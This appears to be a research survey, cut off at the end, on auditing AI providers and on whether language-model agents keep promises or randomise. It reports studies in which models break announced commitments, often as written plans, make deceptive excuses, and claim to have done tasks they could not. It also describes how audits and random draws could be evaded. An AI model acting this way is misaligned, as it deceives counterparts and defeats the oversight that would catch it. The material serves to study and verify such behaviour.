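A provider that cheats to save money has to cheat often, so an auditor can catch it by checking a small share of requests. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the provider corrupts 10% of requests, and an audit detects a corrupted request only 1% of the time but never flags an honest provider. Each audit then has a 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, chance of catching the provider. As with test runs for a rare failure, a 95% chance of catching it at least once takes about three divided by this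 probability, or 3,000 audits. This number doesn't depend on how many requests the provider serves, so the extra work is negligible for a service that handles billions a day.

In IMMACULATE, the auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. The provider commits to the scores behind each token as it serves that token. For an audited request, it must then prove how far those scores are from the ones a full-precision version of the model gives for the same text. Rounding produces small, stable distances, while a different model produces larger ones. The prototype slowed the server by about 1%.

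Rare cheating takes far more audits to detect. If the provider corrupts one request in 1,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 audits. If it corrupts one in a million, the auditor needs about three million, even if the audit recognises every corrupted request. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, which is reasonable for one that wants to cut its computing bill. An operator that tampers with one valuable promise a year would almost certainly escape detection.

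Audits also depend on auditors doing the work. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for networks in which strangers run open-weight models for each other. Since most results are genuine, a lazy verifier could approve everything without checking. VeriLLM therefore requires verifiers to report randomly chosen internal values from their own run of the model. They must commit to these values before any are revealed, so they can't copy each other. Verifiers can appeal to a newly drawn group, which protects the result as long as most verifiers in the whole network are honest.

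Wang and colleagues estimate that verifying a reply takes about 1% as much computation as generating it, but this looks optimistic. Their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of prompt and reply, which gives 1% only if the reply is 99 times as long as the prompt. Based on the speed gain that Karvonen and colleagues cite, the figure would be 20% to 33%, which is still practical for a verifier who checks only a sample of replies.

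| Check | What the verifier needs | Extra cost | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution test | A trusted copy to query | A few hundred tokens or more per audit | The replies have the expected statistics |
| Token-DiFR | Weights, seeds and the full input | One reading of each checked reply | The model and the sampling were right, within a tolerance |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights, the full input and fingerprints | One reading, plus under 1 to 30 bytes per token | The right model processed the text |
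| Trusted hardware | The chip's signed statement | About 20% | The chip ran the approved software |
| Sable | A commitment to the weights | 41 to 50 times the computation | The integer model produced exactly this reply |
| IMMACULATE | A commitment, and proofs on request | About 1% | The provider doesn't cheat on a large share of requests |

### What the provider has to disclose

Token-DiFR takes the least compute of the checks in the table that cover both the model and the draw, but it depends on the provider's help. If a developer keeps its weights secret, the public can't use the check, but the developer can use it on its own servers or could give an auditor access to the weights under a confidentiality agreement. The verifier also needs the full input, the seed, and the code that turns the seed into noise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that companies hosting open-weight models adopt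 a common sampling procedure and let customers set the seed. If a provider could choose the seed afterwards, it could look for one that fits a short message it had altered.

Speculative decoding makes replay harder. A small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, which often doubles or triples the speed. The large model may accept a proposed token, reject it and draw a replacement from adjusted probabilities, or add a token of its own after accepting them all. Each case uses the random numbers differently, so the provider has to record which case produced each token, and the verifier has to run the draft model too. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to do this but haven't tested it.

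Newer serving methods may make this check easier. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) describes one that calculates each random number from the request's seed and the token's position in the text. It does this for speed, because separate GPUs can then produce the same draws without sending them to each other. A verifier who knows the seed could also reproduce the draws.

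### The right model can still break a promise

A passed check shows only that the stated model ran on the stated input. If the supplier's agent promised 40 chairs by Friday and they arrived on Monday, its message would still pass. It would also pass if the operator had told the agent to promise chairs that weren't in stock, because the stated model would write that message when given that instruction. A customer worried about this needs to see the instructions, or at least have the operator commit to them. A provider that secretly compresses its model misleads customers about the service, even though the agent may still keep every promise it makes.

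These checks are more useful when the promise is about the model itself, or when someone has tested a copy and wants to know whether the same agent is now making the decisions. For example, Alice simulated Bobble's assistant before trusting it with her savings, but Bobble could give her an honest copy to simulate and run a different one. Because the assistant can take everything in one transfer, she would have to check the few tokens that order the transfer, rather than rely on an average over thousands, and have her bank hold the money until they pass.

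## Whether language models can carry out a mixed strategy

An agent that has promised to inspect half of all deliveries needs some way to pick that half at random. In experiments, telling the agent's language model the odds and letting it decide rarely works. Models make the same choice almost every time, even though they sample every token at random.

### Asking for 49%

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, told models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and sent each request 100 times. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for "1" 45% of the time, it answered "1" twice in 100 requests. At 49% the models still answered "0" almost every time, and just above 50% they switched to "1". All eight models in the study behaved this way. The models also favoured some words over others, but a tiny change in the stated odds outweighed this bias. At even odds, Gemini chose "sun"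 over "moon" about 98% of the time, but it never chose "sun" when the instruction gave that word a 49% chance.

Raising the temperature to 2, the highest setting Gemini accepts, made almost no difference. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) explain why in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it chose A in all 200 requests. At temperature 1, a 70–30 split requires A's score to exceed B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. On some of their tasks, the gap between the two highest scores was more than 14. With a gap of 14, the second option still has less than one chance in a thousand at temperature 2, and a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

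No operator could use such a setting, because temperature affects every token the model writes. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tried temperatures from 2.5 to 10 on open-weight models. The models often failed to answer in the required format, and their choices still didn't match the intended odds. Temperature may matter even less for a reasoning model, because it has often settled on an answer before stating it.

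These failures extend beyond two-way choices. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. When each draw came from a separate request, 10 of the models failed on all 15.

An opponent can exploit such a model. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows how often a guard inspects each server will pick the one it inspects least. If the guard inspects all four equally often, the attack succeeds 75% of the time. But each model left at least one server almost unguarded, so the attack would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

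### How training contributes

Language models can usually state the correct probabilities. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write them down, it put only about 3% of the probability in the wrong place. When it made one draw per request, it misplaced between 43% and 52%, depending on the prompt's wording. Telling it about its bias or walking it through a sampling procedure barely helped.

Jang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They compared three small instruction-trained models with their base versions, which had been trained only to predict text. Across five tasks, the base versions misplaced 19% to 20% of the probability, while the instruction-trained versions misplaced 34% to 54%. For OLMo 2, whose developer has released every stage of training, the error rose at each stage, from 24% to 44%. Extra training of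 Qwen2.5 on code did not have this effect. One explanation that fits these results is that instruction training rewards the single best answer, so a model learns to give that answer every time.

But the comparison doesn't show that base models can carry out a mixed strategy. A player who ignored the instructions and chose evenly among the options would misplace only 18% of the probability on the same five tasks. The base models' answers were more varied, but on average no closer to the stated odds than this player's would be.

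In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) looked inside the models for what suppresses Nash play. Three larger models always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when they answered without reasoning. In a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, they found an internal signal that pushes the model towards cooperation in its late layers. Adjusting this signal changed the model's choice. The signal depends on the words "cooperate" and "defect", and its effect disappeared when they renamed the actions "circle" and "square".

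This doesn't explain why models fail to mix, because adjusting the same signal did not control the models' choices in matching pennies. In that game, Llama 3 8B drifted towards one side of the coin. The larger models showed heads about half the time, but only by alternating between heads and tails, which an opponent could easily predict. In 12 randomly generated games whose only equilibrium was mixed, none of the four models played close to that equilibrium.

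### A lopsided game of pennies

*Do Language Models Mix?* used a game and a simpler task to separate choosing the right odds from following them. It tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three of the smaller commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The game is matching pennies with one oversized prize. One version has these payoffs:

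| Payoffs (row, column) | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | $800, $100 | $100, $200 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

Row should play each action half the time, which gives Column an average of $150 from either action. Column should play Left one time in eight, which gives Row an average of $187.50 from either action. If Row's big prize were $400, Column should play Left one time in four. As in the three-dollar version of matching pennies described earlier, changing Row's prize changes how Column should play but not how Row should.

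The models reacted to their own prize instead. With the $800 prize or its equivalent at other stakes, all six played Top as Row in at least 95% of their replies when they reasoned first. In a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt with the same payoff ratios, 96% of people also played Top. A Column player who expects this plays Right every time and earns $200 instead of the equilibrium average of $150, while Row gets $100 instead of $187.50. Copies of a model tend to make the same choice, so an opponent can use what it learns from playing one copy against the others.

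A model could average near one half without randomizing. With a prize that made the game symmetrical, Gemma played Top in half of its 1,440 replies as Row, but only because it always picked the first action listed and the experiment listed Top first in half of the prompts.

Many of the models calculated the equilibrium but did not follow it. All 28 sampled replies from Gemma and Qwen gave the correct mix and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

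The game alone can't show whether the models were unable to randomise or just weren't given a reason to. They played once, for imaginary money, against an unnamed participant. The prompt didn't tell them to maximise their winnings or mention randomising. Gemini also named Goeree and Holt in 13% of the replies checked for such mentions, so the game was probably in its training data. A second task removed most of this doubt by dropping the opponent and the prizes and telling the models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability. It used nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%.

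Here too the models nearly always chose the likelier letter. With reasoning on and unequal odds, Gemma and Qwen each did so in all 3,840 of their replies, Haiku and Gemini in all 960 of theirs, and Luna in all but six. The models' frequencies differed from the targets by an average of 15 to 19 percentage points. Always choosing the likelier letter would produce about the same error, averaging at least 15.4 points on these nine targets.

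Reasoning made the choices more deterministic. Qwen's average error was 9 points when it answered immediately and 18 when it reasoned first. Nemotron's error fell from 30 points to 19 with reasoning, but it too chose the less likely letter far less often. Its immediate answers had favoured whichever letter the instruction mentioned first, even if that letter was supposed to come up once in 100 times.

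### Alternation and quotas

A model that starts afresh with each request can't correct for its earlier choices, so in another part of the experiment, each model made ten decisions in a row with the same stated odds and saw a list of its earlier choices. When the odds were even, five of the six models now chose each letter about half the time, but they did so by switching letters 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent who saw one choice could usually predict the next.

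The counts were also too regular. Gemma chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, whereas a fair coin would split evenly in about 12. With odds of one in three, Gemma chose the rarer letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, and Qwen did so in 41. The other models kept choosing the more likely letter almost every time.

Yang and Zhang saw similar behaviour when they asked for two answers in one reply. With the probability of "1" at 49%, the first answer was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1".

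### A random number on request

In the last part of the experiment, the models could call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. They decided whether to call it and how to use the number. In this table's game columns, the tool-use figures cover only the versions with a larger prize, but the opponent's gain is an average over all versions.

| Model | Error with stated odds, without tool → with tool (points) | Game decisions using the tool | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
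|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 → 2.1 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 → 2.7 | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 → 3.0 | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 → 1.4 | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 → 0.9 | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 → 1.0 | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

When the odds were stated, the tool solved the problem. Even a perfect randomiser would have an error of about 2.5 points over as many decisions as the commercial models made, and 1.3 points over the larger number the open-weight models made.

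The tool helped less in the game, where the models had to choose the odds themselves. An opponent who knew their habits could still earn about 4% to 14% more against four of them than in equilibrium. For Haiku and Luna, the remaining gain could be due to chance. Gemma used the tool in 98% of its decisions when the game was symmetrical, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. Nemotron almost always used it but was still the easiest to exploit, because it chose the wrong odds. In the game with the largest prize, it played Left as Column 31% of the time instead of 12.5%.

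The gains come from choosing the best reply to half of a model's answers and measuring how that reply would do against the other half, not from an opponent playing against the model. A real opponent would first have to learn the model's habits, and the models might behave differently with real money at stake. None of these experiments tested the largest models on sale in late 2026, though the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that the weakness isn't confined to small models.

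### Deciding when to randomise

In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) tested whether models would accept a random choice made for them. In the game, two players each have seven horses of different speeds. Each round, both pick an unused horse, and the faster one wins a point. Picking among the remaining horses with equal probability is an equilibrium strategy, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Before each round, the software offered each model a horse picked this way.

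The two weaker models, including GPT-4.1 mini, mostly followed their own plans whatever the prompt said. The three stronger ones, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, took the random horse more often when the prompt told them that this was the equilibrium. They did so mainly against each other, and dropped it against weaker opponents, whose habits they exploited instead.

That makes sense for a player who wants to win, since random play only breaks even. But an agent that had promised to randomise would break its promise by doing this. The experiment ran only ten tournaments per pair of models, and the models date from early 2025. Still, it suggests that operators shouldn't leave a model free to ignore a random draw that others rely on.

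### Making randomness from a string

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) lets a model carry out a mixed strategy without any tool by telling it to write a random string of characters and calculate its choice from that string. For rock-paper-scissors, a model might add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by three and use the remainder to pick its move.

This works because small biases in the characters mostly cancel out. Suppose each character is independent and its code, divided by three, leaves a remainder whose odds are a distance d from even. For a string of n characters, Misaki and Akiba prove that the odds of the final choice are at most

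0.71 × (2d)^n

away from even. If d is 0.25, ten characters bring this below 0.1%. In their tests, two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, came close to the accuracy of an ordinary random number generator. An agent using the method also broke even on average against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs, which beat the same model when it was merely told to choose at random.

Smaller models often get the arithmetic wrong, and a model that uses only the first character keeps whatever bias that character has. The method is also hard for others to check. A model could try several strings in its private reasoning and keep one that leads to the action it prefers. To rule this out, a verifier would have to check how the model chose its reasoning tokens.

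### Taking the draw out of the model

Supplying an external random number avoids this problem. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could reliably use a supplied random number to choose evenly among ten options. Letting a model write its own code for the draw is riskier. Gemini's code environment seemed to restart with the same seed each time, so separate requests produced the same results. Telling Gemini to set the seed from the clock helped, but requests sent at nearly the same moment could still get related numbers. Gu and colleagues recommend a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls.

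Such a tool is also easy to log. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, the software derived each random number from a master seed, the decision's identifier and the draw's index, so an auditor could regenerate every draw without running a model. If the operator had committed to the seed in advance, outsiders could do the same.

The models' use of the tool shows that an operator also has to fix beforehand how a draw determines the choice and how many draws are allowed. With stated odds of p, the models usually chose the named letter if the draw was below p. Sometimes they chose it if the draw was at least 1 − p, which gives the same odds. Gemma used this second rule in 201 of 480 decisions with even odds. Nothing suggests that it was cheating, but a leader who could pick the rule after seeing the draw could always play Top, for example by using the first rule for a draw of 0.3 and the second for 0.7.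 The tool also allowed up to four draws per decision, so a dishonest agent could have kept drawing until it liked the result.

If a short program makes the draw from odds that the model writes down, as described earlier, the model can't decline to use the tool or override its result. If the promise specifies the odds, the operator can put them into the program. If the model has to choose the odds, it may still choose badly, as Nemotron did, but the log will record its choice for each decision, so nobody will have to estimate the odds from thousands of moves.

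## Whether agents break promises by chance or by choice

Most of the evidence suggests that agents break promises mainly by choice rather than because of unlucky draws, so making them deterministic may not make them keep their word more often. When researchers put a language model in the same situation several times, it usually makes the same choice, and a model that breaks a promise has often written beforehand that it would do so. Chance matters more in long tasks, where an agent that can do the job still fails some of the time.

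### Five answers to the same question

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six games. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose its real action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of situations.

The researchers assigned these announcements instead of letting the models write them, and covered every possible combination so that all nine models faced the same temptations. They also told the models to maximise their winnings. Some of the announcements were foolish to keep. In one situation, the model is one of three fishermen sharing a lake that collapses if together they catch more than nine fish. The model has announced that it will catch two fish, and the others have announced four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and nobody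 gets anything. If the model catches one fish instead, the lake survives and everyone gains.

The average also doesn't show whether the models chose deliberately or at random. Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six. A model that ignored its announcement would contradict it half the time in the two-action games and five times in six in the six-action games, or 66.7% of the time on average, whether it always took the most profitable action or picked at random. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7% in groups of three, four and five players.

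Shi and colleagues asked each model five times in each situation at temperature 1 and counted the most frequent answer as its decision, which helps to separate chance from choice. A model that picked at random would give the same answer all five times in 1 of 16 situations with two possible actions, and in fewer than 1 of 1,000 with six. The tested models did so in 62% of situations on average.

| Model | Departed from its announcement | Gave the same answer all five times |
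|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 73% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 45% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 22% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke its promise in about 400 of 756 situations. Its answers to the same situation differed in only about 55 of the 756, so in at least 85% of the situations where it broke its promise, it did so in every answer. Qwen3-30B was the least consistent model and also broke the fewest promises.

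Taking the most frequent of five answers removes some of the chance. As with the majority votes described earlier, it turns a 60% breach rate on a two-way promise into 68%, and a 40% rate into 32%. An agent that always took its most likely action would always break the first promise and never break the second. So 56.6% is probably closer to the breach rate of deterministic versions of these models than a rate based on single answers would be. It is still only a guide, because a model at temperature zero picks the most likely token at each step, and a series of likely tokens can lead to an unlikely action.

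Models were also less likely to break their word when doing so would harm the group. They broke it 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38% of the time when their gain would harm it. If the breaches were random, their rate would not depend on whether the group was harmed.

Models often gave no sign that they were breaking a promise. GPT-5.1 scored 20,428 explanations that accompanied broken promises, and 54% of them either ignored the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. This share ranged from 21% for Qwen3-235B to 89% for GPT-5-nano, and exceeded half for only four of the nine models. But an unacknowledged breach isn't necessarily an accident. In one case, GPT-5-nano announced that it would take one fish, then took five. Its explanation, that the lake could support the catch, was sound but didn't mention the announcement.

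### Breaches written into the plan

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the models make their own promises. Five copies of a model played each game together for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and chose its action after reading the others' announcements. The researchers called a breach premeditated if the agent's plan named a different action from its announcement and the agent then followed the plan. They ran each game 20 times, so each model made 1,000 decisions per game.

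| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97% (100% planned) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Going to a bar that may be crowded | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteering for a costly task | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Paying into a shared pool | 25% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
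| Matching the group's lowest effort | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Of all the breaches in the table, 79% were planned. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Llama broke 10% of its promises at the lake and 99% at the bar, although its sampling had not changed.

Claude's record in the restaurant game shows how quickly such a pattern can shift. All 100 Claude agents broke their promises in the first round, but only 6% did in the second. Nearly all of them still ordered the expensive dish but now announced it honestly, so they hadn't become more cooperative. Llama's agents broke their promises in the other direction, announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left everyone better off than if they had kept their word.

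The clearest exception to planned promise-breaking is GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, where it premeditated only 4.5% of its breaches. In this game, everyone loses $5 unless one player does the task, and those who leave it to someone else gain $1. An agent that reads several offers to volunteer has a new reason to withdraw its own. GPT-5.2's breach rate rose from 10% in the first round to 38% in the sixth, which looks more like a reaction to the other players than chance. Unplanned breaches also outnumbered planned ones in three other cells of the table.

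A written plan to break a promise doesn't rule out chance, because the models sampled their plans too. If an agent writes a dishonest plan in half of its runs, its breach is premeditated, but luck still determines whether a given partner suffers it. Luck matters less the closer that rate is to 0% or 100%. The software also showed each agent its plan again just before the final choice, which may have encouraged it to follow through. And a written plan may not reflect what determined the choice.

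### Incentives, instructions and temperature

Agents also break contracts they negotiated themselves. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), two agents agreed on a catering contract in ordinary language, then carried it out over several weeks of payments and deliveries. The models defected against cooperating partners in 16% to 90% of episodes, and easier contracts didn't lower the rate. Telling the agents not to defect, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned less.

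There is little direct evidence on temperature. *Exploit or conform?* (2026) varied it from 0 to 1 for three models in a game about cooperation, with 1,000 repetitions, and the cooperation rate barely changed. The game didn't test promises, but the result suggests that turning sampling off wouldn't by itself make a selfish model cooperative.

### Accidents at a known rate

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) built chance into the prisoner's dilemma, so they knew which breaches were accidents. Copies of Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds and sent each other messages, while software reversed each chosen action with a probability of 10%. The researchers instructed some copies to be deceptive and others to be benevolent, and gave a neutral group no hidden motive beyond earning as much as possible. After pledging to cooperate, the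 deceptive copies chose to defect 83% of the time, the neutral ones 1% and the benevolent ones never.

A partner sees only the action after the possible reversal, so a neutral agent appears to break about 11% of its pledges and a deceptive one about 76%. One apparent breach multiplies the partner's odds that the agent is deceptive rather than neutral by seven, and two in a row multiply them by 50. The partner can soon tell the two apart, but a single breach can always be blamed on a reversal, and the deceptive agents used the messages to make such excuses. A log of the action before the reversal would expose them immediately.

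Accidental defections did lasting harm even between agents that intended to cooperate. Without messages, neutral agents that had both defected returned to cooperation only 9% of the time. Messages raised this to 22%, because an agent could explain what had happened and announce its next move. Determinism would have prevented some of these breakdowns in cooperation by removing the random reversals, but others began when an agent defected on purpose to test its opponent.

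### Promises beyond an agent's abilities

Some promises will fail no matter what the agent later chooses. A chatbot that offers to remind a user about the rent tomorrow may be unable to, because its software runs only when the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which four small open-weight models without any tools were sent 293 such requests. In 37% of replies, the model promised something it couldn't do, and in another 9% it claimed to have done it already. OpenAI's much larger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies. It usually avoided failing by telling the user that it couldn't help later.

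Human reviewers found that the automatic checker was too strict, but the small models' failure rate would still be at least 31.5% if every case where the reviewers disagreed with the checker for this reason were counted in the models' favour. Most of the requests about remembering something for a later session came from templates, and these produced the most failures.

Sampling can affect whether the chatbot offers a reminder, but once it has, the chance of keeping the promise is zero. A better remedy is to tell the model what its software can do. This cut the failure rate from 46% to 25% when the model had no tools. It made no difference when the model had a scheduling tool, where the remaining failures were often reminders it promised without ever calling the tool. It worked better to have the model rewrite the replies that the checker flagged, which lowered the failure rate by 43 percentage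 points without tools and 13 with the scheduler. But a rewritten reply only withdraws the promise, so the user still gets no reminder.

An agent with the right tools can also forget. *PM-Bench* (2026) puts agents through a simulated week in which they must carry out earlier intentions at the right moment while busy with something else. It finds that recent leading models still have trouble watching for that moment. Other agents misunderstand who can cancel a promise. Wei and colleagues found larger models that drop a promise when a colleague tells them to, and smaller ones that keep a promise after the person they made it to has released them. A deterministic agent that misunderstands the rule will make the same mistake whenever the same situation arises.

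### Keeping twenty promises in a row

Chance does explain many failures in long tasks. If an agent keeps each promise with an independent probability of 95%, it keeps twenty in a row with probability

0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

To manage twenty in a row 90% of the time, it would have to keep each one with a probability of about 99.5%.

Real failures are not independent, because some tasks are much harder for an agent than others. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent attempted 32 test scenarios five times each. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Chance in the individual run could explain only the mixed results.

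*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) found the same clustering in agents that operate a desktop computer. An agent based on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. In a separate set of three runs per task, it succeeded in 57.6% of runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all three runs on 19% of tasks, but it did so on 45%.

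They also ran the closest existing test of what determinism would do. For three smaller models, they compared ordinary sampling with temperature zero on a server whose arithmetic didn't depend on other requests.

| Model | Average success, sampling → deterministic | Success in all three runs, sampling → deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% → 29.3% | 22.2% → 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% → 25.9% | 12.5% → 18.0% |
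| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% → 29.0% | 15.2% → 20.5% |

Two models became more reliable and one became less reliable. Each model's deterministic figures differ between the two columns, so the runs were not all identical, presumably because the desktop still varied between them. Clearer instructions made a larger difference, raising the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three runs from 45% to 58%.

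Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. One of the two task sets involved refunds and bookings. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in four of the five runs scores 0.36. One that succeeds every time scores 1, but so does one that fails every time, so an operator also needs to look at the success rate. Consistency was modest even for recent models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

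### What determinism would change

Suppose a supplier's agent handles 20 identical orders from each of many hotels and keeps 95% of its promises to deliver on time. If its failures are independent, about 36% of the hotels receive every order on time. If the agent is deterministic and fails only because of how 5% of the hotels write their orders, those hotels receive nothing on time and the rest receive everything on time. The agent breaks the same share of its promises in both cases, but one test per hotel reveals the second kind of failure.

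Determinism would prevent a failure if the agent usually does the right thing and fails only when it occasionally samples an unlucky token. If the agent has a settled preference for breaking a promise, determinism would make it break the promise every time, which a client could at least discover by simulating the agent. Determinism would not fix failures caused by a missing tool or a changed web page.

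Setting the temperature to zero can lower or raise the share of promises an agent breaks, depending on how often it breaks each one under sampling. An agent might break three promises in 5%, 40% and 98% of sampled runs, an average of 48%. If temperature zero always produces the most likely action, the agent keeps the first two and breaks the third, which lowers the average to 33%. But if it breaks the second promise in 60% of sampled runs, the average is 54% under sampling and 67% at temperature zero. Fixing a new seed for each promise would not change the sampled rates, but it would make each breach reproducible.

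To measure how often agents break promises by chance and how often by choice, researchers could give an agent the same promises under three conditions. They would let the agent write its own promise, save everything up to the moment of decision, and run it repeatedly from there, using recorded tool replies and a server that adds numbers in a fixed order.

| Condition | Runs per promise | What the runs measure |
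|---|---|---|
| Sampling on, with fresh draws | 60 | How often the agent breaks this promise |
| Sampling off | 2 | Whether the deterministic agent breaks it, and whether the runs match |
| Sampling on, with recorded seeds | 60 seeds, twice each | Whether the draw accounts for all the variation |

If most promises have breach rates near 0% or 100% in the first condition, chance has little effect on whether agents keep them. If many promises have rates in between, the second condition shows whether turning sampling off lowers or raises the breach rate. If two runs with the same seed end differently, the cause is numerical noise or an input the researchers didn't record.

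The researchers should then repeat the experiment, starting before the agent writes its plan, since a random draw at that stage may determine whether it breaks the promise. They should also vary how much the agent gains by breaking its promise. If breaches become more common as the gain rises, the agent is responding to the incentive, even if no single run is predictable.

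## What treaty verification asks of agents and inspectors

Arms-control treaties usually combine fixed duties with random checks. A state promises something definite, such as never enriching uranium above a certain level, and inspectors arrive at times it can't predict. Inspectors need to randomise because a state that knew when they were coming could cheat at other times, but the state can keep its promise without randomising. Similarly, an AI agent acting for a state could keep to the treaty every time, while inspectors choose at random which of its actions to check.

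### Why random visits deter

Suppose a state gains 1 each day it breaks a treaty unnoticed, and loses 9 if inspectors catch it. If they visit with probability p, cheating earns it an average of

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p.

If inspectors visit each day with probability p = 10%, the state's expected gain from cheating is zero. If they instead publish a schedule of visits every tenth day, they make just as many visits on average, but the state can comply on those days and gain 1 by cheating on each of the other nine.

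*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives the general rule for deterring cheating. If cheating brings a gain G and getting caught brings a penalty R, the chance of detection must be at least G/(G + R). If that chance is 5%, the penalty must be at least 19 times the gain. Detection depends on inspectors finding the violation as well as visiting, so inspectors who miss half of the violations in front of them have to visit twice as often.

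Inspectors can reveal how often they will visit, as long as they keep the timing secret. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), a survey of a field that grew out of arms control in the 1960s, shows that an inspector can benefit from being the leader, the player who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the inspector loses 1 for each visit and 20 for each undetected violation. Without a commitment, in equilibrium the inspector visits 10% of the time, the state cheats 5% of the time, and the inspector loses 1 a day on average. If the inspector can bind itself to visiting slightly more than 10% of the time, the state complies, and the inspector loses only about 0.1 a day. The state averages zero in both cases, so the commitment doesn't leave it worse off.

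A limited number of visits causes a further problem. Suppose an inspector has one visit in two weeks, and the state can cheat only once. If the visit comes in the first week, the state knows the second is safe. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, analysed games of this type and found that when the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the state acts legally while inspections remain. In the two-week example, the inspector should visit in the first week with probability 1/11. The state then complies until the visit and cheats afterwards if a week is left. An inspector with enough resources should therefore make a separate draw each week, so that a visit this week doesn't make next week any safer.

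### Surprise inspections of nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. According to its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. But they may make some routine visits without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling".

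At some plants, the operator must also commit to its records before it knows whether anyone will check them. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, proposed extending this method at plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges. The operator would enter data about its uranium cylinders, such as their weights, into a tamper-resistant computer called a mailbox and keep the cylinders on site for an agreed time. Inspectors who arrived at random times could compare the entries with the cylinders.

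Boyer and colleagues calculate how many visits would detect a plant that secretly used part of its capacity. In their example, the operator needs 19 days to produce 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, the amount that the IAEA treats as significant. It avoids the 14-day annual stocktaking, whose date it knows, which leaves 351 days. With 13 random visits, the chance that at least one falls within the 19 days is

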